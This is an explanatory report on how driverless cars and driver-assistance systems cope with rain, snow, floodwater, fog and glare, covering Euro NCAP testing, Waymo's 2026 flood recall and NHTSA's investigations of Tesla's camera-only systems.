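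In the snow tests of January 2019, one car followed a vehicle travelling at 48 km/h about 6 metres more closely when a snow gun was running than in clear air, and the other stayed almost 7 metres further back. Both changes began before the cars came near the snow gun, and Neumeister and Pape suspect that some difference in the surroundings other than the snow was responsible.

Glare is also hard to repeat. The 2018 and 2019 trials used a curve facing the setting sun, with the sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon. In Ohio at that time of year, the sun sinks about a degree every five or six minutes, so each run had slightly different glare. Two of the first three cars also lost the lane on that curve without glare, which left only one usable comparison. The "sun glare" tests of July 2020 took place around midday, when the sun was high, so they are weak evidence of how the cars would handle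 driving into a sunset.

These trials also had few runs. If a car succeeds in all three of its runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds in all seven of seven, the rate could be as high as 35%. Trials this small can expose a common failure, such as car B's braking in the spray, but not a rare one.

These trials are also poor at detecting whether a software update has made a car worse. Suppose a car passes all seven runs in rain before an update and five of seven after it. Even if the update changed nothing, two failures among the 14 runs would both fall after it by chance nearly one time in four.

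Collecting data on the road avoids the problem of making artificial rain, but it makes cars harder to compare. One manufacturer may have collected its data in drizzle on a motorway and another in a downpour in a city. Euro NCAP's documentation rules let assessors see such differences but cannot ensure that both cars are tested in the same conditions.

### Tuning to a published test

Two laboratories need exact instructions to get the same result, and manufacturers can read those instructions too. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) has an appendix that sets out which robustness layers apply to which scenarios. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the conditions for the checks.

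Euro NCAP guards against software tuned to its tests mainly by making the set of possible tests too large to learn one by one. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases. It now has eleven combinations of speeds and seven impact positions, before any layers are added. Software that performs well across that range has probably improved in ways that matter on the road, even if its engineers had the test in mind.

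Random selection works only for the layers that Euro NCAP itself tests. For rain, fog and low sun, the manufacturer knows the requirement, collects the data and decides which drives to submit. An assessor could limit that choice by asking for every drive on which the car recorded rain in a given period, including those in which the braking failed or switched itself off.

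## Waymo's recall over flooded roads

The track trials sprayed water at cars but never flooded the road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The city's airport had 112 millimetres of rain that day, and two flash flood warnings were in force in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

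Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. The company filed it on 30 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), though the regulator's records give 1 May. The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles that Waymo could run without a driver. No car had to go to a workshop, because under American law a recall can be a change to software or to how a company operates its cars.

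### The car detected the water and drove on

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads, its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. In San Antonio, the car detected water on a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h, slowed down and drove into it.

The summary in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes software that may let a vehicle slow and then drive into standing water. It does not mention that the car had detected the flood, so anyone who read only the summary could assume that the car had missed it.

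The planning software was therefore at least partly at fault, because it slowed the car instead of stopping it after the perception software had detected possible deep water. Perception may have contributed too, because the car had not established whether the road was passable. Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath it. A car with a stored map of road heights could estimate the depth by subtracting the road's height from the height of the water's surface. The recall report leaves the cause blank, so it is not public whether Waymo's software did anything like this.

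Slowing down is a good response to many uncertain hazards, such as a pothole, but it does little to protect a car in deep water. A car with a footprint of nine square metres displaces about 0.9 tonnes of water for every 10 centimetres of depth above its floor, so a 2.2-tonne car begins to float when the water is about 25 centimetres above its floor. Its tyres then lose their grip however slowly it is moving.

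A simple rule for the decision compares the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that the water is too deep, the car should stop when

p × (cost of entering deep water) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop)

If entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is deep is above about 0.1%. Such a car would also stop for a lot of puddles. Traffic Technology Today reports that in early May a Waymo car stalled at water on a road in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty. A needless stop may cause a rear-end collision on a fast road or block an ambulance in a city. An update that fixes the San Antonio fault could easily cause more of these stops, so engineers need to count both needless stops and entries into deep water.

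A benchmark that scores object detection would probably have missed the fault. The ten categories that nuScenes scores cover vehicles, people, cones and barriers, but not water. Even with a floodwater label, the benchmark would have given the San Antonio car credit for detecting the water. A better test would be closed-loop. It would fill the same dip in the road to several known depths and record whether the car crossed, stopped or turned around.

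A second Waymo recall, over construction zones on freeways, involved the same two parts of the system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes that defect to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. Zoox, another American robotaxi company, issued a recall over smoke in July 2026. As with floodwater, a car can detect smoke without being able to determine whether the road is passable. But slowing down helps more in smoke, because it gives the car time to brake for whatever the smoke hides.

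### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo changed its operations on the day of the accident. As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' operational design domain, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It told FOX Weather that it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

These measures reduce how often a car meets a flooded road, but don't improve how it handles one. Suppose a fleet would meet 100 flooded roads a year and drive into five of them. If the new limits keep it away from 90 of those roads, the expected number of accidents falls from five a year to one every two years. That is a large gain in safety, and Waymo achieved it within hours. But a car that meets one of the other ten roads still has a 5% chance of driving in, so its robustness has not changed.

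The limits also depend on knowing where and when a flood will happen. More than 50 millimetres of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour on 20 May, a month after Waymo applied the interim remedy to every affected car. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that streets flooded before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. It said official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring, so the other inputs evidently did not keep the cars away either. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

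One car in Atlanta needed recovery, and Waymo said that "a handful" of others were held up for a time. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was a passenger in one that got stuck three times:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself.
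- Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were moving more easily. An agent had to reverse it again.

This is one passenger's account, but it suggests a wider problem than the recall describes. The recall concerns faster roads, not places like a church car park. Entering water at normal speed is also consistent with a failure to detect it, whereas the San Antonio car had detected the water and slowed. The first incident is especially troubling for a Level 4 system, which is supposed to reach a safe stop without human help, because a car that cannot recognise floodwater may choose a flooded place to stop.

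### A software update, and more cars stuck in water

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston because of the storms. San Antonio had been without service since April. The company also took its cars off all American freeways while it worked on software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. Service in Atlanta resumed later in May.

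Waymo did not resume service in San Antonio until September. By then it had made its weather alerts respond faster and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the company opened the service to everyone in the city in October. Unlike the interim remedy, better detection and routing could make a car more robust. Waymo has not published figures showing by how much, such as how many flooded roads the new version avoids or how often it stops at a harmless puddle.

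It is also unclear whether this update is the final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA said that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report describing that remedy. No amended report on the flood recall appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Waymo cars then got stuck in San Francisco on 18 November, when 59 millimetres of rain fell on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said at least five were stranded on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend the service until about 11 a.m.

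These failures looked different from the one in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking junctions, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water, and no report mentions a car being swept away. The software may have become more cautious, in line with the simple rule above, or the water may just have been shallower or slower. Judging the update would require knowing how many flooded streets the cars met that morning, how many they avoided, and whether every car was running the new version.

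### When Waymo suspends its service

Waymo was already suspending service in bad weather before the recall. In December 2025 it stopped its San Francisco cars because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, before the bad weather arrived. Waymo cited forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and official advice to avoid travel, and said it would restore service gradually as the weather improved.

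Suspending service based on a forecast avoids the problem in Atlanta, where water arrived before the alert, but it also halts service on days when the streets stay passable. Waymo has published little about which conditions lead it to suspend service. Waymo (2022) described using detailed weather data to decide how to operate at a given time and place. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) promises clear guidelines on when cars will operate in local conditions but gives no limits for rainfall, water depth or snow. It also describes each car as a mobile weather station that shares its data with the others in the city. In principle, the first car to meet a flooded street could warn the rest before any official alert.

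### Testing in snow and heavy rain

The same 2025 article, published six months before the San Antonio accident, says that Waymo's system handles rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but it gives no results for heavy rain. Even good results in rain would not show that the system can handle floods, because rain mainly interferes with the sensors, while a flood makes the road impassable.

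Waymo gives more detail about snow. It has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It tests extreme situations, such as losing grip on ice, on closed courses. Simulation lets it keep testing through the summer and cover rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking when grip is low. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

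That distance is enough to find common faults but too short to measure how often serious ones happen. The conditions also varied widely. PhillyVoice reported that the filmed test drive in Philadelphia took place on a freshly ploughed street with a dusting of snow, while the cars met harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit.

Denver should have provided much of the experience, but its first winter with Waymo's cars was its hottest and driest in nearly a century, as Metzger reported in *Westword*. Waymo opened to the public there in September 2026 and was still testing in snow and other winter conditions in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A company spokesperson had earlier told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo would suspend operations in snowfall its technology could not handle, so people in Denver may find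 the taxis unavailable on snowy days.

Waymo's newest taxi, the Ojai, uses the sixth generation of the company's driving system and is meant to handle winter weather better. The flood recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations. Better sensors and heaters help a car detect hazards, but the San Antonio car had already detected the flooding.

### Does the crash record cover storms?

Waymo argues more broadly that its cars crash less often than human drivers. In May it cited 170 million miles of driving, over which it calculated that its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. By the end of June the total had passed 270 million miles, and Waymo estimated that at least 841 people had avoided injury because its cars crash less often.

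Human drivers stay on the road in many storms that stop Waymo's service, so comparing their crash rates could make Waymo look safer than it is. The effect is probably small, though. If people did 1% of their driving in severe weather and crashed five times as often in it, their average crash rate would be only 4% higher than their rate in ordinary weather (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04). A difference that small could not explain the much larger advantage Waymo reports.

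For the same reason, the overall record is weak evidence about storms. A system could do several times worse than people in floods and still have an excellent average if it drove very few miles in them. The 270 million miles come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, which have little snow, and they leave out San Antonio. Even in one of those five cities, the San Antonio accident would not be counted in the injury figures, because the car was empty, though it could have been carrying a passenger.

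Suspending service in a storm is often the safest choice for Waymo's own passengers, but some of them will travel anyway. After Knudsen's taxi got stuck for the third time in Atlanta, a human Uber driver picked her up. Any crash on that trip would have counted against human drivers, even though she was on the road in a flood partly because Waymo's car had failed. A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers would need the miles and crashes of each in each kind of weather, and the hours when Waymo suspended service.

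## Tesla's switch to cameras only and the updates that followed

A single accident revealed a fault in how Waymo's cars handle flooded roads, but NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has spent more than four years tracing the effects of Tesla's 2021 switch to cameras only and has not finished.

In May 2021, Tesla announced that its Model 3 and Model Y would lose their forward radar and rely on cameras, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. Tesla named the new design Tesla Vision. It also turned off the radar in older cars with a software update, without a workshop visit, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

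Since then, NHTSA has investigated Teslas that brake for no reason and Teslas that crash in glare, fog or dust. The driver-assistance systems involved range from cruise control to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

### The argument for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave two reasons for the switch in a post that Jalopnik quotes. He said the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more error than information. He also argued that people drive by sight, so cameras connected to a neural network should be able to do the same.

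The first reason has a sound technical basis. Because radar can confuse a bridge with a stopped car, software that trusts it will sometimes brake for nothing. Combining a poor sensor with a good one can also make the result worse. Suppose that on a clear day, a camera measures the sideways position of the car ahead with a typical error of 0.2 metres, and a radar does so with a typical error of 0.6. If the errors are independent, a plain average of the two has a typical error of

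√(0.2² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.32 metres

This is worse than the camera alone. The best weighting, 90% camera and 10% radar, gives an error of 0.19 metres, barely better than the camera's 0.20. An engineer looking at clear-weather results could reasonably decide that the radar was not worth the trouble.

The result is different in fog. If the camera's error grows to 2 metres while the radar's stays at 0.6, the best weighting of the two gives an error of 0.57 metres, less than a third of the camera's alone. Musk's claim could therefore be true of average driving but not of driving in fog. To benefit from the radar, though, the software would have to recognise the fog and change the weights.

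The comparison with human drivers has a similar weakness. People can drive in fog by sight because they notice that they can't see far and slow down. A car that relies on cameras also has to detect when its images are poor.

快科技 repeats earlier reports that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. He reportedly wrote later in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available.

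### Braking with nothing ahead

On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22002, of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Owners had reported that their cars slowed suddenly on a clear road with cruise control, Autopilot or FSD switched on, a fault known as phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the record that closed the case, reports that in a typical event a car at motorway speed lost 16 to 32 km/h in one to three seconds. Many events happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

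Slowing by 24 km/h in two seconds takes firm braking. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres. At 105 km/h, a car following one second behind has a gap of 29 metres and would not hit the Tesla, but a car only 8 metres behind would. The lack of collisions therefore depended partly on other drivers keeping their distance.

NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day it opened the case. By the end of the case it had 1,182, while Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own. A manufacturer can have more than 20 times as many reports of a problem as the regulator.

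NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the switch to cameras in mid-2021, but this does not show that the switch caused the braking. Complaints to NHTSA began to rise only in November 2021, several months after Tesla stopped fitting radar to new cars. During those months, the number of cars without radar was growing, and Tesla was also releasing other software.

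### Did the updates cure it?

Tesla released two updates aimed at the unexpected braking, version 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and version 2022.4.5.17 in March. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The obvious inference is that the updates worked, but the number of complaints depends on more than the software:

complaints = number of cars × braking events per car × share of events that owners report

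Publicity changes the share of events that owners report. Suppose 500,000 cars each have one false braking event every ten months, which makes 50,000 events a month. If owners report one event in 500, NHTSA receives 100 complaints a month. If a news story raises the share to one in 100, NHTSA receives 500, without any change in the cars. If an update then halves the number of events and reporting returns to one in 500 as the story fades, complaints fall to 50 a month. That is a 90% drop in complaints from an update that reduced false braking by 50%.

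Publicity contributed to the number of complaints in PE22002. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a recall of faulty Tesla software in autumn 2021, the opening of the investigation and several media stories. Complaints rose from about 1.6 a day in the last two months of 2021 to 4.6 a day between the start of 2022 and the opening of the investigation, and false braking is unlikely to have become almost three times as common in that time.

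The closing record gives no complaint counts for the months just after the updates, which would be the most informative. If its later yearly figures refer to complaints sent to NHTSA, about 800 of the 1,182 complaints arrived between the opening of the case and the end of 2023. A burst of complaints in the first few weeks, before the second update, would support the idea that the updates fixed the problem, while complaints that continued long after it would count against that idea.

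The size and length of the decline do suggest a real improvement. Complaints fell from 4.6 a day to one every eight days in 2024, and they stayed low even though Tesla's driver assistance was often in the news. Some owners probably got used to the braking, stopped using the system or saw no point in complaining twice, but these reasons are unlikely to explain the whole decline. The many later versions of the software may have contributed as much as the two updates in early 2022.

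Comparing complaints about the old and new versions during the same week would give a much clearer answer. An update usually takes days or weeks to reach every car, so both versions are in use for a while. If the owners of 100,000 cars with the old version made 60 complaints in a week and the owners of 100,000 with the new version made 15, publicity could not easily explain the difference, because it affects both groups. However, owners who install updates early may differ from the rest, and a driver who has read about a fix may be less inclined to complain.

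In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked which software each car was running at the time of each incident, which would allow a comparison between versions. It also asked for details of 148 video clips that an earlier review had classed as false slowdowns, including the speed before and after each slowdown and the hardest braking. The closing record includes no results by version.

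The 2024 request defined the defect broadly, including false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking, but the closing record treats automatic emergency braking as a separate matter. Changing the definition can change a count even if the cars stay the same, so figures from different stages of the case may not be comparable.

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, a reason that Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) also gives. It did not find that the updates had fixed the fault, and it said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Part of its reasoning was that the cars never came to a complete stop. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two cars that did stop on freeways before the impacts. If false braking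 caused either stop, the hazard would be greater than NHTSA's record suggests.

### A faulty release found overnight

The autumn 2021 recall (21V846) is much stronger evidence of a regression. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) traces it to a single firmware release, 2021.36.5.2. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* identifies that release as FSD Beta 10.3, a test version for selected owners.

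Tesla sent out the release late on Saturday 23 October 2021. The new software interrupted communication between the car's two computer chips when the car woke from either of two standby modes, in which one chip sleeps to save power. As a result, the networks that process video on that chip ran irregularly, and the software sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle. It could then mistake a car driving ahead for one coming towards the Tesla, which set off false collision warnings and emergency braking.

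Owners began reporting the problem on Sunday morning, and Tesla received 39 reports in two days. Within hours it cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars it disabled the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a corrected version. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a formal recall covering 11,728 cars.

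The cause is clear because the fault appeared with one release, engineers could trigger it repeatedly, and they could no longer trigger it with the corrected version. Complaints were a good signal because about one owner in 300 reported a sudden and frightening change within two days. The Drive quotes a description of the release as "almost undrivable". A fault that made braking slightly worse once a month would have taken much longer to notice.

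Tesla's tests before the release evidently missed the fault. It appeared only after a particular sequence of events, so a test that began with both chips already awake could not have found it. Replaying recorded drives on a data-centre computer would also have missed it, because the fault lay in the communication between chips in the car. Tesla limited the harm by giving the release to a small group first. But cars with emergency braking disabled as part of the response had less protection until the corrected version arrived.

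This recall cannot explain most of the complaints in PE22002. The faulty release was in use for only a few days, on fewer than 12,000 cars, and it sounded a chime and displayed a message when it braked the car. But the recall made false braking by Teslas a news story just before complaints to NHTSA began to rise.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

False braking frightens people, and they complain about it. But if FSD fails to recognise fog and drives through it without incident, the driver may never know that anything went wrong. Evidence about how FSD handles poor visibility therefore comes mainly from crashes.

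NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three cars were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, including the one death and one other injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary stage on 18 March. In a second record with the same title and date, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers about 3.2 million cars and will also examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek (2026).

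The focus of the case also changed. In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. Since 2026, the agency has described it as a failure of degradation detection, the software that should warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough. Tesla introduced this software when it began removing radar, and sent the software to both new and existing cars.

Degradation detection software is necessary because perception can output "no car ahead" both when the road is empty and when fog hides it, so the software has to assess the image itself. From NHTSA's questions to Tesla, it appears that a trained network gives each situation a confidence value and that the software acts if the value passes a threshold.

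At 105 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react travels 58 metres before braking and another 61 metres while stopping, so a warning must come about 120 metres, or four seconds, before an obstacle. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, the obstacle is still hidden at that point, so the software has to respond to the fog itself, without waiting to detect a danger in it.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have helped most in these cases. It is less clear that radar would have saved the pedestrian, because a pedestrian's radar echo is much weaker than a car's.

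### An update that might have affected three of nine crashes

The pedestrian died on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

"Affected" could mean that the car would have stopped in time, or only that the driver would have been warned slightly earlier. Even if it means the car would have stopped, the update would have made no difference to six of the nine. The sample is also so small that three out of nine gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 70% for the true share.

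The comparison also cannot reveal regressions, only improvements, because the old software failed in all nine cases. To find regressions, Tesla would also need to test the new version on foggy drives in which the old one gave a timely warning. NHTSA's concern covers the system both as originally deployed and as later updated. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

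### Where to set the alarm

Improving an alarm is difficult because it can be wrong in two ways. The invented figures below are for 10,000 stretches of road, 100 of them in fog thick enough to require a warning. The software gives each stretch a fog score between 0 and 1 and warns the driver if the score is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Fog detected | Fog missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Correct decisions overall |
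|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 198 | 29% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 71% | 99.3% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 178 false alarms but misses 30 more stretches of real fog. Drivers would complain less about pointless warnings. The overall share of correct decisions would also rise, because fog is so rare that an alarm that never went off would be right 99% of the time.

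Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids about six false alarms for each extra miss, so it makes sense only if a miss is less than six times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 avoids about 53. Since a miss can kill someone, a threshold below 0.3 might be justified, but even at 0.3 only one alarm in eleven is real, and drivers may learn to ignore the alarms.

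Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms without making the detector better. If a new version at some setting detected 88 foggy stretches with 100 false alarms, it would beat the old version at a threshold of 0.5 on both detections and false alarms. But someone who knew only that false alarms had fallen from 198 to 100 could not tell whether Tesla had improved the software or just made it less sensitive.

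The same trade-off applies to braking. An update can stop a car from braking for shadows by requiring stronger evidence of an obstacle, but the car may then respond later to a real obstacle in haze. No public evidence shows that the 2022 braking updates had this effect. A fall in complaints about false braking cannot rule it out, because owners are unlikely to report the problem until their car fails to detect a real obstacle in time.

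### NHTSA's questions about regressions and warnings

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests, including several for the figures needed to judge such a trade-off. For two versions of the detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA asked for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and cases where the software correctly gave no alarm. It also asked for the thresholds and the reasons for any changes to them. Another question covered every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections or braking in poor visibility, and whether any of these updates had led to more misses.

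NHTSA noted that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents, and asked for the current definition, any earlier ones and the method of calculation. The definition matters because a new version can have many negative flips (cases the old version handled correctly and the new one does not) and still do better in total. A company that stopped counting flips and compared only the totals could report fewer regressions without improving its software. NHTSA also asked for comparisons between versions and for tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla removed radar.

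In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has also asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond.

There could be a good reason for the change. A loud red warning that is usually false annoys drivers, and they learn to ignore it. But a silent yellow one works only if the driver looks at the screen, and a driver in fog should be looking at the road. A weaker warning can also cancel out better detection. Suppose the old software detected 50% of dangerous fog and drivers noticed 90% of its warnings in time. Drivers would then have noticed a warning in time in 45% of cases. If the new software detects 70% but drivers notice only 60% of the quieter warnings in time, that figure falls to 42%, even though a test of the detection software alone would show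 a large improvement.

The letter also covers "direct photon counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 had solved the glare problem. The term suggests that the networks use the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve differences in brightness that processing removes, which should help in moderate glare. They can't recover detail where the light was too bright for the sensor to record, or restore light that fog has scattered. NHTSA asked which cars and versions have the feature and whether Tesla changed the alarm thresholds because of it. If Tesla relaxed the thresholds too far, the feature could improve the images but leave drivers with fewer warnings when the images were still poor.

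Tesla had also given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone, and asked for the related emails, tests and safety assessments. The title suggests someone at Tesla saw value in radar, but it does not show whether the document reports measurements, argues a case or describes a few incidents.

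NHTSA's definition of poor visibility leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, reasoning that wipers and headlights can deal with them. Even a favourable result would therefore be weak evidence of how well FSD drives on a wet night. NHTSA also asked Tesla to check 15 public statements against what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe this claim have less reason to take over when snow or fog hides the road.

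Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on regressions, "Radar Saves Us" and reducing false detections. The answers on the alert's colour and chime and on the counts for the two detection systems were still due in August. None of the answers appears to be public as of early December 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still open in October.

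Much of the evidence may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla sought confidentiality for a presentation on photon counting. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that Tesla also asked the agency to keep an entire answer confidential, so that answer has no public version.

### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla's best argument for its current design is its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles for each crash that set off an airbag. Tesla estimates that the average American car has one such crash every 699,000 miles. Manually driven Teslas with features such as emergency braking active had one about every 2.1 million miles. This is a fairer comparison because the cars are similar,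 and it shows that cars using FSD travelled 2.4 to 2.7 times as far between such crashes.

That is a substantial advantage, but FSD achieved it with a human supervising. Drivers may also switch FSD off in thick fog, so the most dangerous miles would count as manual driving. The figures also don't compare FSD with and without radar. Tesla could have made that comparison by measuring how the same older cars performed in fog before and after it turned their radar off.

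Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, in which case Tesla's automatic system receives nothing.

Late reports make it harder to link crashes to updates. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit after finding that many Tesla crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) followed in October. If a software version is in use for two months and its crash reports take six months to arrive, Tesla will have replaced the version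 before anyone can detect a problem from them.

Crashes in poor visibility are so rare that even complete reports would give only a rough measure of an update's effect on them. If they fell from six in one year to three in the next, with the same mileage, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in four even if the update had no effect. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage and for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each relevant update. Near misses and late warnings are more common than crashes, so tracking them would show an update's effect sooner.

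Owners' complaints can also point to the wrong cause. In December 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. The agency concluded that the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal. Investigators can use complaints to decide where to look, but they then need vehicle data to establish what the car did.

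### Snow and condensation on the cameras

A camera can also lose its view because something covers it. This happened with Actually Smart Summon, a driver-assistance feature that moves a Tesla across a car park while the user supervises from a phone. NHTSA opened investigation PE24033 on 6 January 2025 and eventually counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, among millions of uses. Nobody was hurt, and most of the damage was minor.

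In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras, and the car hit a parked vehicle. Summon did not detect the blockage, and the users did not stop the car, although the app showed the blocked view.

NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists six software updates that Tesla made during the investigation.

| Date | Updates | Purpose |
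|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Two | Detect blocked cameras |
| 20 January 2025 | One | Miss fewer blockages from snow or condensation |
| 30 January 2025 | One | Miss fewer blockages from snow or condensation |
| 6 February 2025 | One | React better to moving gates |
| 20 November 2025 | One | Add object detections from a separate network |

The first two updates came nine days after the case opened, and two more on blocked cameras followed within about two weeks. Tesla had identified further requirements for checking visibility, which suggests that the first pair failed to detect some snow or condensation. A company that can release updates quickly can correct a fault in stages, but it needs to test each stage for missed blockages and for false alarms on clear cameras.

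A blocked lens should be easier to detect than fog. A patch of snow stays in the same part of the picture while everything around it changes, and a car that has not yet moved can stay where it is. Fog thickens gradually around a car that is already travelling fast. Success with Summon would therefore be only weak evidence that FSD's alarm works on the road.

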